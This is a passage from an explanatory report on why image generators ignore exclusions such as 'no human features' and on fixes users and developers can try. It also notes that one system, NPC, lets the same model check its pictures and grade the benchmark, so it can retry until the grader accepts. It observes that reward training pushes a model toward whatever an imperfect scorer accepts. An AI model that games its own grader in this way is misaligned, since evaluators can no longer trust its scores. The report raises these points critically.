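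They suspect that what the model produces as the opposite of a prompt differs from what a person would expect. They leave the main prompt empty and use the user's text as the negative prompt, which produces a picture as unlike the request as possible. When the text described a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, the result was a white house with a garage and a lawn. A person or a captioning program then describes that picture, and the description becomes the negative prompt for a second attempt.

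For prompts with two animals or objects, people judged the new picture more correct in 64% of comparisons and the original more correct in 19%. For prompts about people, the figures were 58% and 28%.

This would probably not help the lizard, though. The opposite of p = (1, 0.6, 0.8) is −p, and using it as the negative prompt at a strength of 7.5 gives 14p, or (14, 8.4, 11.2). Everything in the original prediction grows in proportion, including the human part. The method makes a model follow its interpretation of the prompt more closely, and for the lizard that interpretation already includes human features.

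Park and colleagues' system, NPC, starts from the faulty picture instead. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4.1 checks whether the picture matches the prompt and, if not, describes the error.
2. A smaller language model describes everything in the picture.
3. The same model uses both descriptions to suggest five negative prompts.
4. The software ranks the suggestions by comparing embeddings, without making any new pictures.
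5. FLUX.1-dev tries them in that order until GPT-4.1 accepts a picture.

The suggestions can include things that aren't wrong in themselves. In one example, the prompt asked for a green fire hydrant, a black elephant and a brown TV, but the hydrant came out yellow. The negative prompt "yellow fire hydrant" raised the share of attention on the prompt's key words from 0.069 to 0.096. "Vintage television", which had nothing to do with the error, still raised the share to 0.075.

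On GenEval++, a set of 280 difficult prompts, NPC got 57.1% right, compared with 37.1% for Bagel, the best of the other models. The fairer comparison is with FLUX.1-dev on its own, which got 31.4%. Even this comparison favors NPC, because it can generate several pictures per prompt while the others get one. GPT-4.1 both checks NPC's pictures and grades the benchmark, so NPC can keep trying until a picture passes the model that will grade it. Park and colleagues don't separate the benefit of the negative prompts from that of the extra attempts.

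GenEval++ tests colours, numbers, sizes and positions, not exclusions. For "a female lizard warrior, no human features", NPC would depend on GPT-4.1 noticing that the breasts violate the prompt. Elfatairy and colleagues found that AI judges are unreliable on this kind of question. If GPT-4.1 accepts the first picture, NPC returns it without trying a negative prompt.

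## What can a user change in the prompt or the picture?

A user can't retrain the model, but can reword the prompt, add a reference image, repaint part of the result or have a second model check it. Rewording costs the least, so it makes sense to try that first. The lizard prompt has three problems, and each needs its own change:

| New version of the prompt | What changed | Problem it addresses |
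|---|---|---|
| "a female lizard warrior" | The exclusion is gone | Naming human features can put them in the picture |
| "a female lizard warrior, flat scaled chest, reptile skull" | The prompt describes the body | "No" is too weak to remove anything |
| "a mottled brown agama warrior, flat scaled chest, reptile skull" | Traits of a species replace "female" | The model associates "female" with women's bodies |

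### Three changes to the lizard prompt

Deleting "no human features" from the prompt is the change with the best evidence. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, five open models almost never drew a forbidden thing, such as a horse in a bathroom, once its name was replaced with a blank. But models rarely add a horse to a bathroom unprompted, while "a female lizard warrior" may produce breasts without any mention of them. Deleting the exclusion only removes the anatomy that the exclusion itself was causing.

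The second change is to describe what the model should draw in place of the unwanted anatomy. A first attempt might read "flat scaled chest, reptile skull, no visible sex differences". The last phrase should be cut because it is another exclusion and mentions sex again. As the chest forms in the image, "flat" and "scaled" can then influence it along with "female", and the model doesn't have to process "no".

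The closest measurement comes from Gautam and colleagues, who found that open models handle opposites, such as "dirty" for "clean", better than plain exclusions. The gap was widest for Qwen-Image-2512, which scored 0.051 out of 1 with opposites and 0.011 with plain exclusions, so even the better wording was far from reliable. Adobe users who tried "flat chest" on pictures of women also found that it made no difference.

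The third change replaces the word that causes the association, and the replacement can come from a real species. The female rainbow agama, an African lizard, is a mottled brown, while a dominant male in the breeding season has an orange head and a blue body. Most viewers won't recognise a brown agama as female, though, unless another picture shows the male or the story around the picture explains the difference.

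Prompt FAQs' *How do I stop stuff from showing up in my image?* (2026) advises, "Prompt what it looks like, not what it is." For example, it replaces "a unicorn without a horn" with a white horse with a flowing mane. The guide reports much higher success rates with this approach but gives no figures, and there seems to be no test of it.

The same rule could apply to "warrior", which probably leads the generator to add a human torso. The user could replace it with the parts they want, such as "standing upright, holding a spear, in a leather harness". That still describes a human pose, so it may not help much.

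One good picture isn't enough to show that a new wording works. In the thread *Why Can't ChatGPT*, the user who had got a bear and a rug added "Forget everything you know about what a room looks like" and reported that it worked, but the next picture might have come out right without that sentence.

Ten pictures per version are better, but still not many. If breasts appear in eight out of ten pictures with the old prompt and three out of ten with the new one, a difference at least that large would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Using the same random seed for both versions makes the comparison fairer, but some services, including Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3, have no seed setting.

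### What the companies recommend

The companies all recommend describing the desired picture in detail. They disagree about whether to write exclusions as well.

Google advises against listing what to leave out of an image. *The ultimate Nano Banana prompting guide* (Davaajav and Chinoy, 2026) tells users to "Describe what you want, not what you don't want". Google Cloud's guide has nearly the same rule, but it rewrites "no cars" as "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic". That prompt still contains an exclusion, and a street is an easy case.

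Black Forest Labs' guide to FLUX 3 advises users to identify the unwanted thing, ask what would fill the space without it, and describe that. For example, "A landscape without buildings" becomes "untouched wilderness with open natural terrain". If the thing keeps appearing, the guide recommends moving the replacement closer to the start of the sentence and adding details such as its material and colour.

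Replacement wording can add something the user never asked for. The guide changes "a person without a hat" to "a person with loose hair falling to the shoulders", which may remove the hat but also gives the person long hair. Someone designing a lizard would need to choose replacements more carefully.

OpenAI, by contrast, tells users in its guide to state exclusions. Its sample prompt for a portrait of an elderly sailor ends with "No glamorization, no heavy retouching." These phrases are about style, and the guide's other examples mostly exclude text, logos and watermarks. None of these excluded things is as closely tied to the subject of the picture as breasts are to "female".

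Midjourney asks users to put exclusions after "--no" instead of in the description. This has the same effect as giving those words a weight of −0.5. For clothing, however, the company recommends naming what the picture should show, because its moderation system reads each word after "--no" separately and may treat "--no modern clothing" as a request for no clothing.

These differences roughly match the test results. In the experiment with the blanks, GPT-Image-1.5 left out things the prompt forbade by name more reliably than Google's Nano Banana, and far more reliably than FLUX.1-dev. Gautam and colleagues counted no successes for Midjourney v7 in 228 pairs, although their software undercounts successes. Exclusions that would fail in other generators may work in OpenAI's.

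But the tests used older models than the current guides cover, and the guides give examples of their advice but no success rates. A user with an OpenAI model could reasonably try both wordings. With FLUX, the description is the better first choice.

### Letting a language model rewrite the prompt

A language model can reword the prompt, most simply by deleting the exclusion. Park, Lee and colleagues describe how a system called LMD handles "a panda in a forest without flowers". Its language model identifies "flowers" as unwanted and passes on only the panda and the forest. For the lizard, this would produce the first prompt in the table, which still includes "female".

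Tencent's *PromptEnhancer* (2025) trains a language model to rewrite prompts as fuller descriptions, without changing the image generator. For each prompt, the language model produces several rewrites, and the image generator draws a picture from each. A scoring model rates the pictures, and training steers the language model towards the kinds of rewrite that scored well.

The scoring model covers 24 abilities, including negation (for example, "a bowl of beef noodles, no scallions"). Tencent reports that the rewrites made pictures from its HunyuanImage 2.1 match their prompts better overall. Because an overall gain combines so many abilities, it is weak evidence that the rewrites help with exclusions.

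Rewriting a prompt can also make the picture less accurate. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared six rewriting methods by the share of a prompt's requirements that the pictures met. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original prompts scored 61.7%. Prompts rewritten by BeautifulPrompt, which aims for more attractive pictures, scored 38.2%, and those rewritten by TARA, the paper's own method, scored 69.9%.

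TARA looks at a picture before rewriting anything:

1. A language model splits the prompt into separate requirements.
2. A second model checks each requirement against the first picture.
3. The software chooses a repair for each failure according to its type, such as an exact number for a wrong count.
4. A language model combines the repairs into one new prompt, and the generator draws one more picture.
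5. The software keeps the new picture only if it meets more of the requirements.

The last step protects users from rewrites that fix one error and introduce another. But TARA's eight error types include one for a missing object and none for an unwanted object. Breasts on the lizard might count as a wrong attribute, but only if the list of requirements mentions the chest.

Users can also ask a chatbot to rewrite the prompt to mention only what the picture should show. When a product rewrites prompts automatically, it helps to read the result. Qwen-Image's official rewriter, for example, tended to keep exclusions, and the forbidden thing then appeared more often. Google Cloud's programming interface for Imagen returns the rewritten prompt along with the picture, so a user can check whether it still contains "no human features".

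### Showing the model what to draw

A reference image can show a body that is hard to describe. Google's Nano Banana models accept up to 14 reference images in one request. In one of Davaajav and Chinoy's examples, a napkin sketch supplies the structure of an armchair and a fabric sample supplies its texture. A user could similarly combine a rough drawing of a flat-chested lizard with a photograph of real scales.

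A drawing might work better than words because it specifies the outline directly, and the early steps of generation settle the outline. OpenAI's guide has an example that turns a drawing into a realistic picture, with instructions to keep the layout and proportions and add no new elements. For a character who appears in several pictures, Google DeepMind's *How to create effective image prompts with Gemini Image* recommends clear reference images and a distinct name for each character.

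None of this advice comes with measured success rates for anatomy. A reference image can also fail, as it did for the Adobe Express user who uploaded a fully clothed angel and still got pictures with half-exposed breasts.

If a picture is good except for the chest, the user can repaint only that part. Some tools accept a mask, which marks the area to change. With GPT-Image-2.6, the user can circle the area on a transparent layer. In OpenAI's example, the user circles a striped vase and asks the model to make it solid blue and keep everything else the same. Both versions of the model changed the vase and removed the circle.

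Black Forest Labs points out that a request to remove something from an existing picture is "an instruction, not a negation". "Remove the cat from the sofa" names an action and a thing the model can find in that picture. When the prompt is "A sofa without a cat" and the model is generating a new picture, there is no existing picture in which to find the cat.

Removing breasts from a picture of a lizard is harder than removing a separate object, such as a cat, because the lizard still needs a torso. "Replace the chest with flat, overlapping belly scales" is therefore a better instruction than "remove the breasts". The armour may also need editing if the model shaped it around the breasts. Leaving "female" out of the editing prompt is sensible too, since the word could bring the same anatomy back.

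Edits can change things outside the marked area. OpenAI recommends making one change at a time and repeating what should stay the same. To keep part of the picture identical down to the pixel, the user has to paste the edited part into the original.

### Checking the picture and trying again

Software can repeat these corrections automatically. *Self-correcting LLM-controlled Diffusion Models* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. A language model lists the objects to look for, and a detector marks each one it finds with a box. The language model compares the boxes with the prompt and returns a corrected set. To delete an object, the software replaces its area with random noise, and a diffusion model redraws that area.

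On prompts with exclusions, DALL·E 3 was right 25% of the time, and one round of correction raised this to 90%. LMD+, which has a language model plan the layout before drawing, reached 100% without any correction.

These results are less impressive than they look. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that the LMD benchmark, which Wu, Lian and colleagues used, scores its pictures with an object detector. The benchmark's detector could miss the same objects as the loop's detector. The exclusions also concern whole objects, which a detector can put a box around, rather than body parts such as the lizard's breasts. Even if the loop's detector found those, the generator might add them again when it redrew the area.

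Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, tested a loop with newer models. After each picture, a checking model can stop, request an edit, return to the previous picture or start again. The researchers compared this with drawing the same number of separate pictures and choosing the best. For the hardest prompts, which combine seven elements, they report these shares of fully correct pictures:

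| Image model | Best of many separate pictures | Loop combined with separate attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| Nano Banana | 55.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 51.3% | 61.9% |

The gains took more computation, since Qwen-Image could use up to 16 drawing or editing steps per prompt and the other two models up to 12. These prompts also mostly test whether a model can include things rather than leave them out.

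The study's other experiment is closer to the lizard problem. GPT-Image-1.5 had to remove the objects from a scene one by one, and a scene counted as complete only if people accepted every step. The model completed 36 of 56 scenes with four separate attempts per removal, and 43 with feedback from the checking model.

In one scene, the first edit removed a small ladder but left its shadow. The checking model detected the shadow, and the next instruction mentioned both the ladder and its shadow. A similar loop might detect that the lizard's breasts are gone but her breastplate is still shaped to fit them.

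The checking model can also cause errors. When a prompt called for a lively flamingo, its instruction to make the bird more "animated" produced a cartoonish one, so it had to go back a step. The share of correct pictures also depended on the checker, ranging from 66.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B to 74.0% with Gemini Pro on a sample of prompts.

Checkers are especially risky for exclusions because they often misjudge whether something is absent. Generating new pictures until one passes also becomes less reliable the more often the generator fails. As an invented example, suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct pictures and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, about 63% of the accepted pictures will be correct. If it is right only 5% of the time, about 17% will be.

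Asking a checking model about each requirement separately, without negation, can make its judgments more reliable. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement with people was 48.2 points when it judged the whole prompt at once, 66.5 when it checked each requirement separately with the negation in the question, and 74.3 when the questions left the negation out. For the lizard, the questions would be "Does the figure have breasts?" and "Does it have hair?", with "no" as the right answer to both. The checker should also confirm that the chest is in the frame.

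### One stereotype in exchange for another

Corrections take time and can introduce new errors. One of the ten artists de Groote and Riccio interviewed compared the process to "correcting a kid". She had asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting white women, so she added "Japanese". The generator then replaced the bright office with one that had darkness outside the windows, which she connected with a stereotype about overwork in Japan.

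De Groote and Riccio call this a secondary bias, meaning that correcting one stereotype sets off another. A designer found something similar when she asked for a tired café owner at the end of a long shift. The blonde women often smiled and posed anyway. When she changed the description to Gambian or Latin American, the women stopped smiling and concentrated on their work.

Avoiding a word can cause the same kind of problem. An artist who wanted a realistic picture of a Japanese girl in a kimono kept getting anime, apparently because of the word "kimono". The prompt "A girl in Japanese traditional ethnic costume" produced a realistic picture, but the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese.

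With so few pictures per prompt, some of these changes could be due to chance. Still, they are a good reason to check the whole picture after each correction, not only the part that was wrong before.

The rewritten lizard prompt has similar risks. Without "female", the model may draw a male, as it apparently did with the Aztec leopards. "Reptile head" is probably safer than "reptile skull", which could produce a lizard with a head of bare bone because captions use "skull" mostly for skeletons.

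## What can developers change in the data or the model?

Developers can change the pictures and captions that an image generator trains on, and what the training rewards. They can also alter the finished model or filter its output. Most of these changes weaken the association between "female" and a woman's body, and only a few address the model's failure to act on "no". Researchers have hardly tested any of them on non-human figures.

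### Removing sexual pictures

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2. Its staff trained classifiers on a few hundred examples, then had people label the pictures that were hardest to classify. They set the classifiers to catch nearly all the sexual and violent pictures. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, mostly pictures that didn't break OpenAI's rules. The company accepted this because it is easier to add something to a model later than to remove what it has already learned.

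To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full collection and the other on the filtered one. The filtered version produced less explicit content when prompted for it, but it also drew fewer women. For "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men.

The captions pointed to the same problem, since filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

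Filtering addresses the first fault, the learned association, but it probably doesn't work very well for the lizard. Most drawings of clothed dragonborn with breasts stay in the training data, and in Friedrich and colleagues' retraining experiment, filtering made no difference to ordinary prompts. OpenAI's improvement was also for prompts that asked for explicit content, and the lizard's designer isn't asking for any.

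Users have blamed badly drawn bodies in later versions of Stable Diffusion on filtering. This is plausible, because a model that has seen few unclothed bodies has less to learn anatomy from. Schneider and Hagendorff found that Stable Diffusion models drew nude women more accurately than nude men, but they didn't compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. OpenAI could have made that comparison with its two versions of GLIDE, but it reports only on explicit content and bias, not on how well each version drew bodies.

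### Making some pictures count for more

OpenAI corrected for the loss of pictures of women during filtering by giving the remaining pictures different weights. In its example, half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dog pictures and 50% of the cat pictures, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training penalty for errors on dog pictures restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing the model each dog picture twice.

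Real collections don't divide so neatly, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. The guess sets the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude, because a more precise one might have learned exactly which pictures the filter removes instead of broad categories such as pictures of women.

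After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias. The weighted frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

This reweighting corrects how many women the model draws but not what they look like, and it could make the lizard's problem worse because the highest weights go to pictures that resemble the removed ones. If the classifier responds to revealing clothes as well as to gender, a picture of a woman in a bikini that narrowly passed the filter would get more weight than one of a woman in a raincoat. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened.

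A developer could also weight the lizard pictures themselves. In the invented collection of 50 pictures captioned "female lizard warrior", 45 showed breasts and five didn't, so each of the five would have to count nine times to make the split even. The risk is that a model that sees the same five drawings nine times as often might start to reproduce them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes copied training pictures, and that nearly all the copied pictures had many near-duplicates in the data. New drawings of flat-chested female lizards would be safer, but someone has to make them, and they might not help with other animals, such as a female snail.

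### Rewriting the captions

Changing captions is cheaper than commissioning art. Developers could, for example, mention breasts in the caption of every picture that shows them. Pictures captioned only "a female lizard warrior" would then mostly show flat-chested lizards, and the model could learn to draw those when a prompt doesn't mention breasts.

Seshadri and colleagues' count of engineers gives this some indirect support, because the model matched the pictures whose captions didn't mention gender. So what captions omit seems to affect what a model draws by default. Nobody appears to have tried this with anatomy, and the captioning software would have to recognise a chest under armour.

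Developers can also address the second fault by adding captions that state what a picture lacks. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) does this with templates. The software takes a captioned picture and looks for an object that is in another picture's caption but not in this one's. For "A dog playing a ball" and the object "boy", it produces "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around." GPT-4o generated 46 such templates so that the model wouldn't learn just one phrase.

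Captions leave things out, so a new caption that says what is absent from a picture can be false if it is based only on the old caption. For example, if a picture shows a boy next to a dog but its caption mentions only the dog, a new caption that adds "no boy" would be wrong. Park, Lee and colleagues avoided this for NegationCLIP by having a second model check the picture.

Both projects trained text encoders, not image generators. Elfatairy and colleagues found that NegationCLIP barely helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their benchmark. They conclude that better results will probably require training or conditioning on examples that contain negation.

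No published project seems to have trained an image generator specifically on negated prompts. In November 2026, Gautam and colleagues still listed training on paired prompts as future work. Their 759,869 pairs would supply the text but not the right pictures, because the models they tested mostly drew the forbidden thing. A developer might create the missing picture by editing the ambulance out of the picture that shows it. For the lizard, the developer would need two drawings of the same warrior, one with breasts and one without, and captions that differ only in that respect.

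### Rewarding the model for leaving things out

In reward training, the model makes several pictures for a prompt, software scores them, and the training makes pictures like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Developers don't need correct pictures in advance, but the results depend on how well the software scores.

Simply rewarding the absence of breasts would be a mistake, because a model could earn the reward by drawing an empty landscape. Gautam and colleagues have a formula that guards against this, though they used it to evaluate models and not to train them:

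score = ½ × (presence when asked for + 1 − presence when forbidden) × how much of the rest survives

Here are three ways a model might respond to "no breasts", with invented values:

| Response | Presence when asked for | Presence when forbidden | Rest of the picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the breasts and keeps the lizard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Draws the breasts anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
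| Leaves out the whole lizard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The formula ranks the responses sensibly, but the values have to come from software, and the programs Gautam and colleagues used are often wrong. Training would push the model towards whatever those programs accept.

Training a model against an imperfect score can make its pictures worse. When *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with several reward models, HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours and UnifiedReward made the pictures unnaturally dark. The paper's own method avoided both problems by having a judging model compare pictures with one another instead of scoring each one separately.

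The method also made FLUX.1-dev much better at following prompts in general. The test was UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Negation falls under "grammar", together with skills such as working out what a pronoun refers to. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) introduces another method, G²RPO, and reports results on the same benchmark:

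| Reward training of FLUX.1-dev | Overall score, before and after | Grammar score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GRPO | 61.30 → 69.46 | 60.96 → 63.27 |
| UnifiedReward | 61.30 → 63.62 | 60.96 → 62.43 |
| HPSv2 | 61.30 → 58.77 | 60.96 → 58.02 |
| G²RPO | 61.59 → 69.21 | 60.83 → 58.82 |
| MixGRPO | 61.59 → 66.60 | 60.83 → 59.49 |
| DanceGRPO | 61.59 → 66.06 | 60.83 → 59.63 |

The two best methods raised the overall score by about eight points, but one raised the grammar score by only 2.3 points and the other lowered it by two. Reward training that improves the overall score apparently doesn't improve negation as a side effect. However, the grammar changes are small enough that chance may explain some of them, and negation is only part of the grammar score, so it could have changed differently.

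It may still be possible to train models to handle negation. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored 91.21 for grammar, and ByteDance's image model Seedream rose from 60.30 in version 3.0 to 78.88 in version 4.0. The benchmark can't show whether better data, rewards, text encoding or prompt rewriting caused the improvement.

Reward training can narrow what a model does well. With G²RPO, the score for following a requested style fell from 84.60 to 76.20. Pref-GRPO raised its style score and all four measures of picture quality, though the training took 64 GPUs. UniGenBench includes animals and human-like characters, so it is more relevant to the lizard than most tests, but its main results are grouped by skill and don't show how well models drew those characters.

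Rewarding a model for drawing lizards without breasts would require software that can recognise breasts on a reptile. Elfatairy and colleagues' scoring software is fast enough for this kind of training, at 0.78 seconds per picture, but it doesn't cover lizards.

### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer draws a certain thing. Gandikota and colleagues published one of the best-known methods in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It starts with two copies of the model and trains only one of them. The unchanged copy predicts the noise twice, once with an empty prompt (e) and once with the name of the concept (c). Given the concept's name, the other copy learns to predict:

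target = e − η(c − e)

The strength η sets how far the model should steer away from the concept. Training reduces the squared difference between the copy's prediction and the target.

In the earlier guidance example, the prediction for "breasts, hair, human face" was (0, 1, 0.7), where the numbers stand for lizard, human and female. With e at zero and η at 1, the target is (0, −1, −0.7). This subtraction is much like a negative prompt's, but it becomes part of the model and applies to every user.

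That makes erasure the wrong tool for "a female lizard warrior, no human features". The user wants to keep breasts out of one picture, but other users may want a medical illustration, a classical nude or a woman in a dress. Erasing "human" would be worse, because it would ruin most other people's pictures and could also remove the warrior's hands and upright posture.

Erasing "breasts" might not remove them from the lizard. The method changes how the model responds to the name of a concept, and the prompt "a female lizard warrior" doesn't contain that word. The word "female" might still be enough to produce them. Erasing "female" would be more thorough, but then the user couldn't ask for a female character.

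Park, Singh and colleagues similarly object that editing a model is often irreversible and may affect its other abilities. They add that methods that suppress a concept in the text work poorly when the exclusion depends on context. For example, a user who asks for one bakery without bread still wants bread to appear in other bakeries.

Researchers also compared several methods of erasing artists' styles. Removing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a method called RECE lowered the PickScore, an automatic estimate of which pictures people would prefer, from 21.71 to 18.55. Another method, MACE, raised it from 20.33 to 20.87 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so erasure doesn't always damage quality. The researchers had a competing method of their own, and they didn't test anatomy or non-human characters.

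### Editing the embedding of one prompt

The competing method is DeRO, which Park, Singh and colleagues published in October 2026. It leaves the model alone and changes only the embedding of the current prompt, before the drawing starts. For "a bakery without bread", it works as follows:

1. A language model receives two short descriptions, one of the unwanted thing ("bread") and one of the wanted scene ("an empty shop interior with clean shelves").
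2. It writes sets of prompts for both, such as a counter stacked with warm loaves and a counter with empty display racks. From every 20 candidates, the software keeps the one closest in meaning to the short description.
3. The text encoder converts the prompts into embeddings. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the main direction in each set.
4. The software uses the two directions to remove the bread from the original embedding while keeping the bakery.
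5. The image model draws from the edited embedding.

The fourth step uses this formula, in which x is the original embedding:

new x = (I − B)S x + S(I − B)x

S keeps only the part of an embedding that lies along the wanted direction, and B keeps only the part along the unwanted direction. The identity matrix I changes nothing, so (I − B) removes the unwanted part. The formula applies S and (I − B) in both orders and adds the results.

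A simplified example shows why one removal isn't enough. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, one for "lizard warrior" and one for "woman's body", and that x = (1, 0.8). The wanted direction is (1, 0). The unwanted one is (0.6, 0.8), because prompts about a lizard warrior with a woman's body also describe a lizard warrior. The real method also subtracts each set's average first, which this example leaves out:

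| Version of the embedding | Lizard warrior | Woman's body |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Only the unwanted direction removed | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| DeRO | 0.90 | −0.48 |

Removing the unwanted direction alone also removes about three quarters of the lizard warrior. DeRO keeps most of it.

Park, Singh and colleagues tested DeRO on 480 prompts with exclusions, such as a burger without cheese. The scores come from TIFA, which uses an AI model to answer questions about each picture, and run from 0 to 1:

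| Image model | Without DeRO | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.595 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.476 | 0.518 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.512 | 0.610 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.661 | 0.842 |

On FLUX.1, the guidance method NAG did nearly as well, at 0.826. The prompt's wording made a large difference. When the prompt used "empty", DeRO scored 0.951 and NAG 0.820. When it used "no", as the lizard prompt does, NAG scored 0.942 and DeRO 0.802, barely above the 0.762 of plain FLUX.1.

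The user study is more convincing than the TIFA results, because TIFA normally relies on mPLUG, whose judgments agreed poorly with people's in Elfatairy and colleagues' tests. Thirty-two people compared the methods. For matching the prompt, DeRO got a preference score of 0.54, against 0.35 for NAG and 0.12 for the unmodified model.

DeRO addresses both faults by removing an association from the embedding when a prompt contains an exclusion. It adds very little computing time, and the automatic quality scores rose slightly for all four models. Its main drawback is that it depends on well-written extra prompts. In one test, the score was 0.650 with the best kind of prompts and 0.526 with the worst.

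In the lizard example, someone, or a language model, has to describe a female lizard warrior who doesn't have a woman's body. If the description includes the word "female", the wanted direction may contain the association that DeRO is supposed to remove, but if the word is left out, DeRO may remove the character's sex along with her breasts. A user could also give a good description directly to the image generator as the prompt, and the main comparisons don't test whether DeRO does better than that.

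Park, Singh and colleagues changed a dentist's gender by removing the "man" component from the embedding of "dentist" and adding one for "woman". A developer could try subtracting "woman" from "female lizard" in the same way. But they showed this only in sample pictures, and a single direction was enough because gender has an obvious one. For bread in a bakery, they found that the unwanted content was spread over related things such as cakes and trays. A woman's body may be just as hard to isolate, and their tests covered objects and artists' styles, not human anatomy on animals.

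### Checking the finished picture

Once a model is in use, its developer can still check each picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, shows how these checks can replace some data filtering. The company loosened the broad filters that had removed so many pictures of women from the training data. It relied more on narrow filters for material such as graphic sexual content, and added safeguards around the model.

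An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures when the prompt asked for nothing sexual. OpenAI saw this for all genders, but especially for women. One such prompt described a shocked woman called Sarah with her arms folded near her chest, and another described a person enjoying a picnic in the park.

OpenAI built a classifier to detect unsafe pictures. It combines CLIP's image encoder with a small network that outputs a safety score. OpenAI trained the first version on labels based on the prompts, which didn't work well because an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. The first version also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive.

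To fix that, OpenAI pasted parts of racy pictures into 100,000 harmless ones, covering 20% of each. It also pasted harmless pictures into other harmless ones, so that the classifier couldn't just learn to detect pasting. On 64 difficult pictures, many with small offensive areas, the first version of the classifier caught 1.6% and the final version caught 78.1%. On another test set, the final version wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable pictures, down from 22.3%.

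When the classifier flags an image, the system can generate it again with classifier guidance, which steers the process away from anything likely to trigger the classifier. OpenAI reports that after this change, prompts chosen to provoke unrequested suggestive images did so 0.7% of the time, but it doesn't give the earlier rate.

Classifier guidance suits the lizard case better than a filter that only blocks images, because the user still gets a picture. It addresses the first fault and works whether or not the prompt contains an exclusion. But this classifier detects sexual content, so a lizard with breasts under a breastplate would probably pass. The same method could work with a classifier for "human anatomy on an animal", although nobody seems to have published one. That classifier would have to stay off when a user wants a mermaid.

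OpenAI's more recent system cards focus on harmful requests. For its *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0, the company tested the model with prompts designed to break its rules. In the faster mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures (22%) broke them. A check on finished pictures caught 87.3% of these, and adding a check on the prompts raised that to 96.1%. In the slower "thinking" mode, only 6.7% of pictures broke the rules before any blocking, because the model had learned to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

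OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports similar tests. For the larger model, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and 0.52% of these prompts produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The latter figure was 2.07% for Images 2.0, but the difference could be due to chance.

Neither 2026 card reports how often an ordinary prompt produces a suggestive picture of a woman, the problem OpenAI described in 2023. The newer models may no longer do this, but good results on tests with harmful requests aren't evidence of that. The tests also don't cover non-human characters as a separate group.

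### A safeguard that added people

As another safeguard, OpenAI had ChatGPT add details such as gender and ethnicity to vague prompts to make DALL·E 3's pictures of people more diverse. According to the 2023 card, this sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

Its example is a kingdom of tiny potato kings. One rewritten prompt describes a palace built of golden potatoes, then adds a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. The model may have followed that prompt correctly. The human features came from the rewriter, so a better exclusion or cleaner training pictures would not have removed them.

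The same thing could explain the breasts on the EN World user's lizardfolk rogue. If the user was using DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, the rewriter might have made the rogue a woman before passing on the prompt. There is no way to tell without the rewritten prompt.
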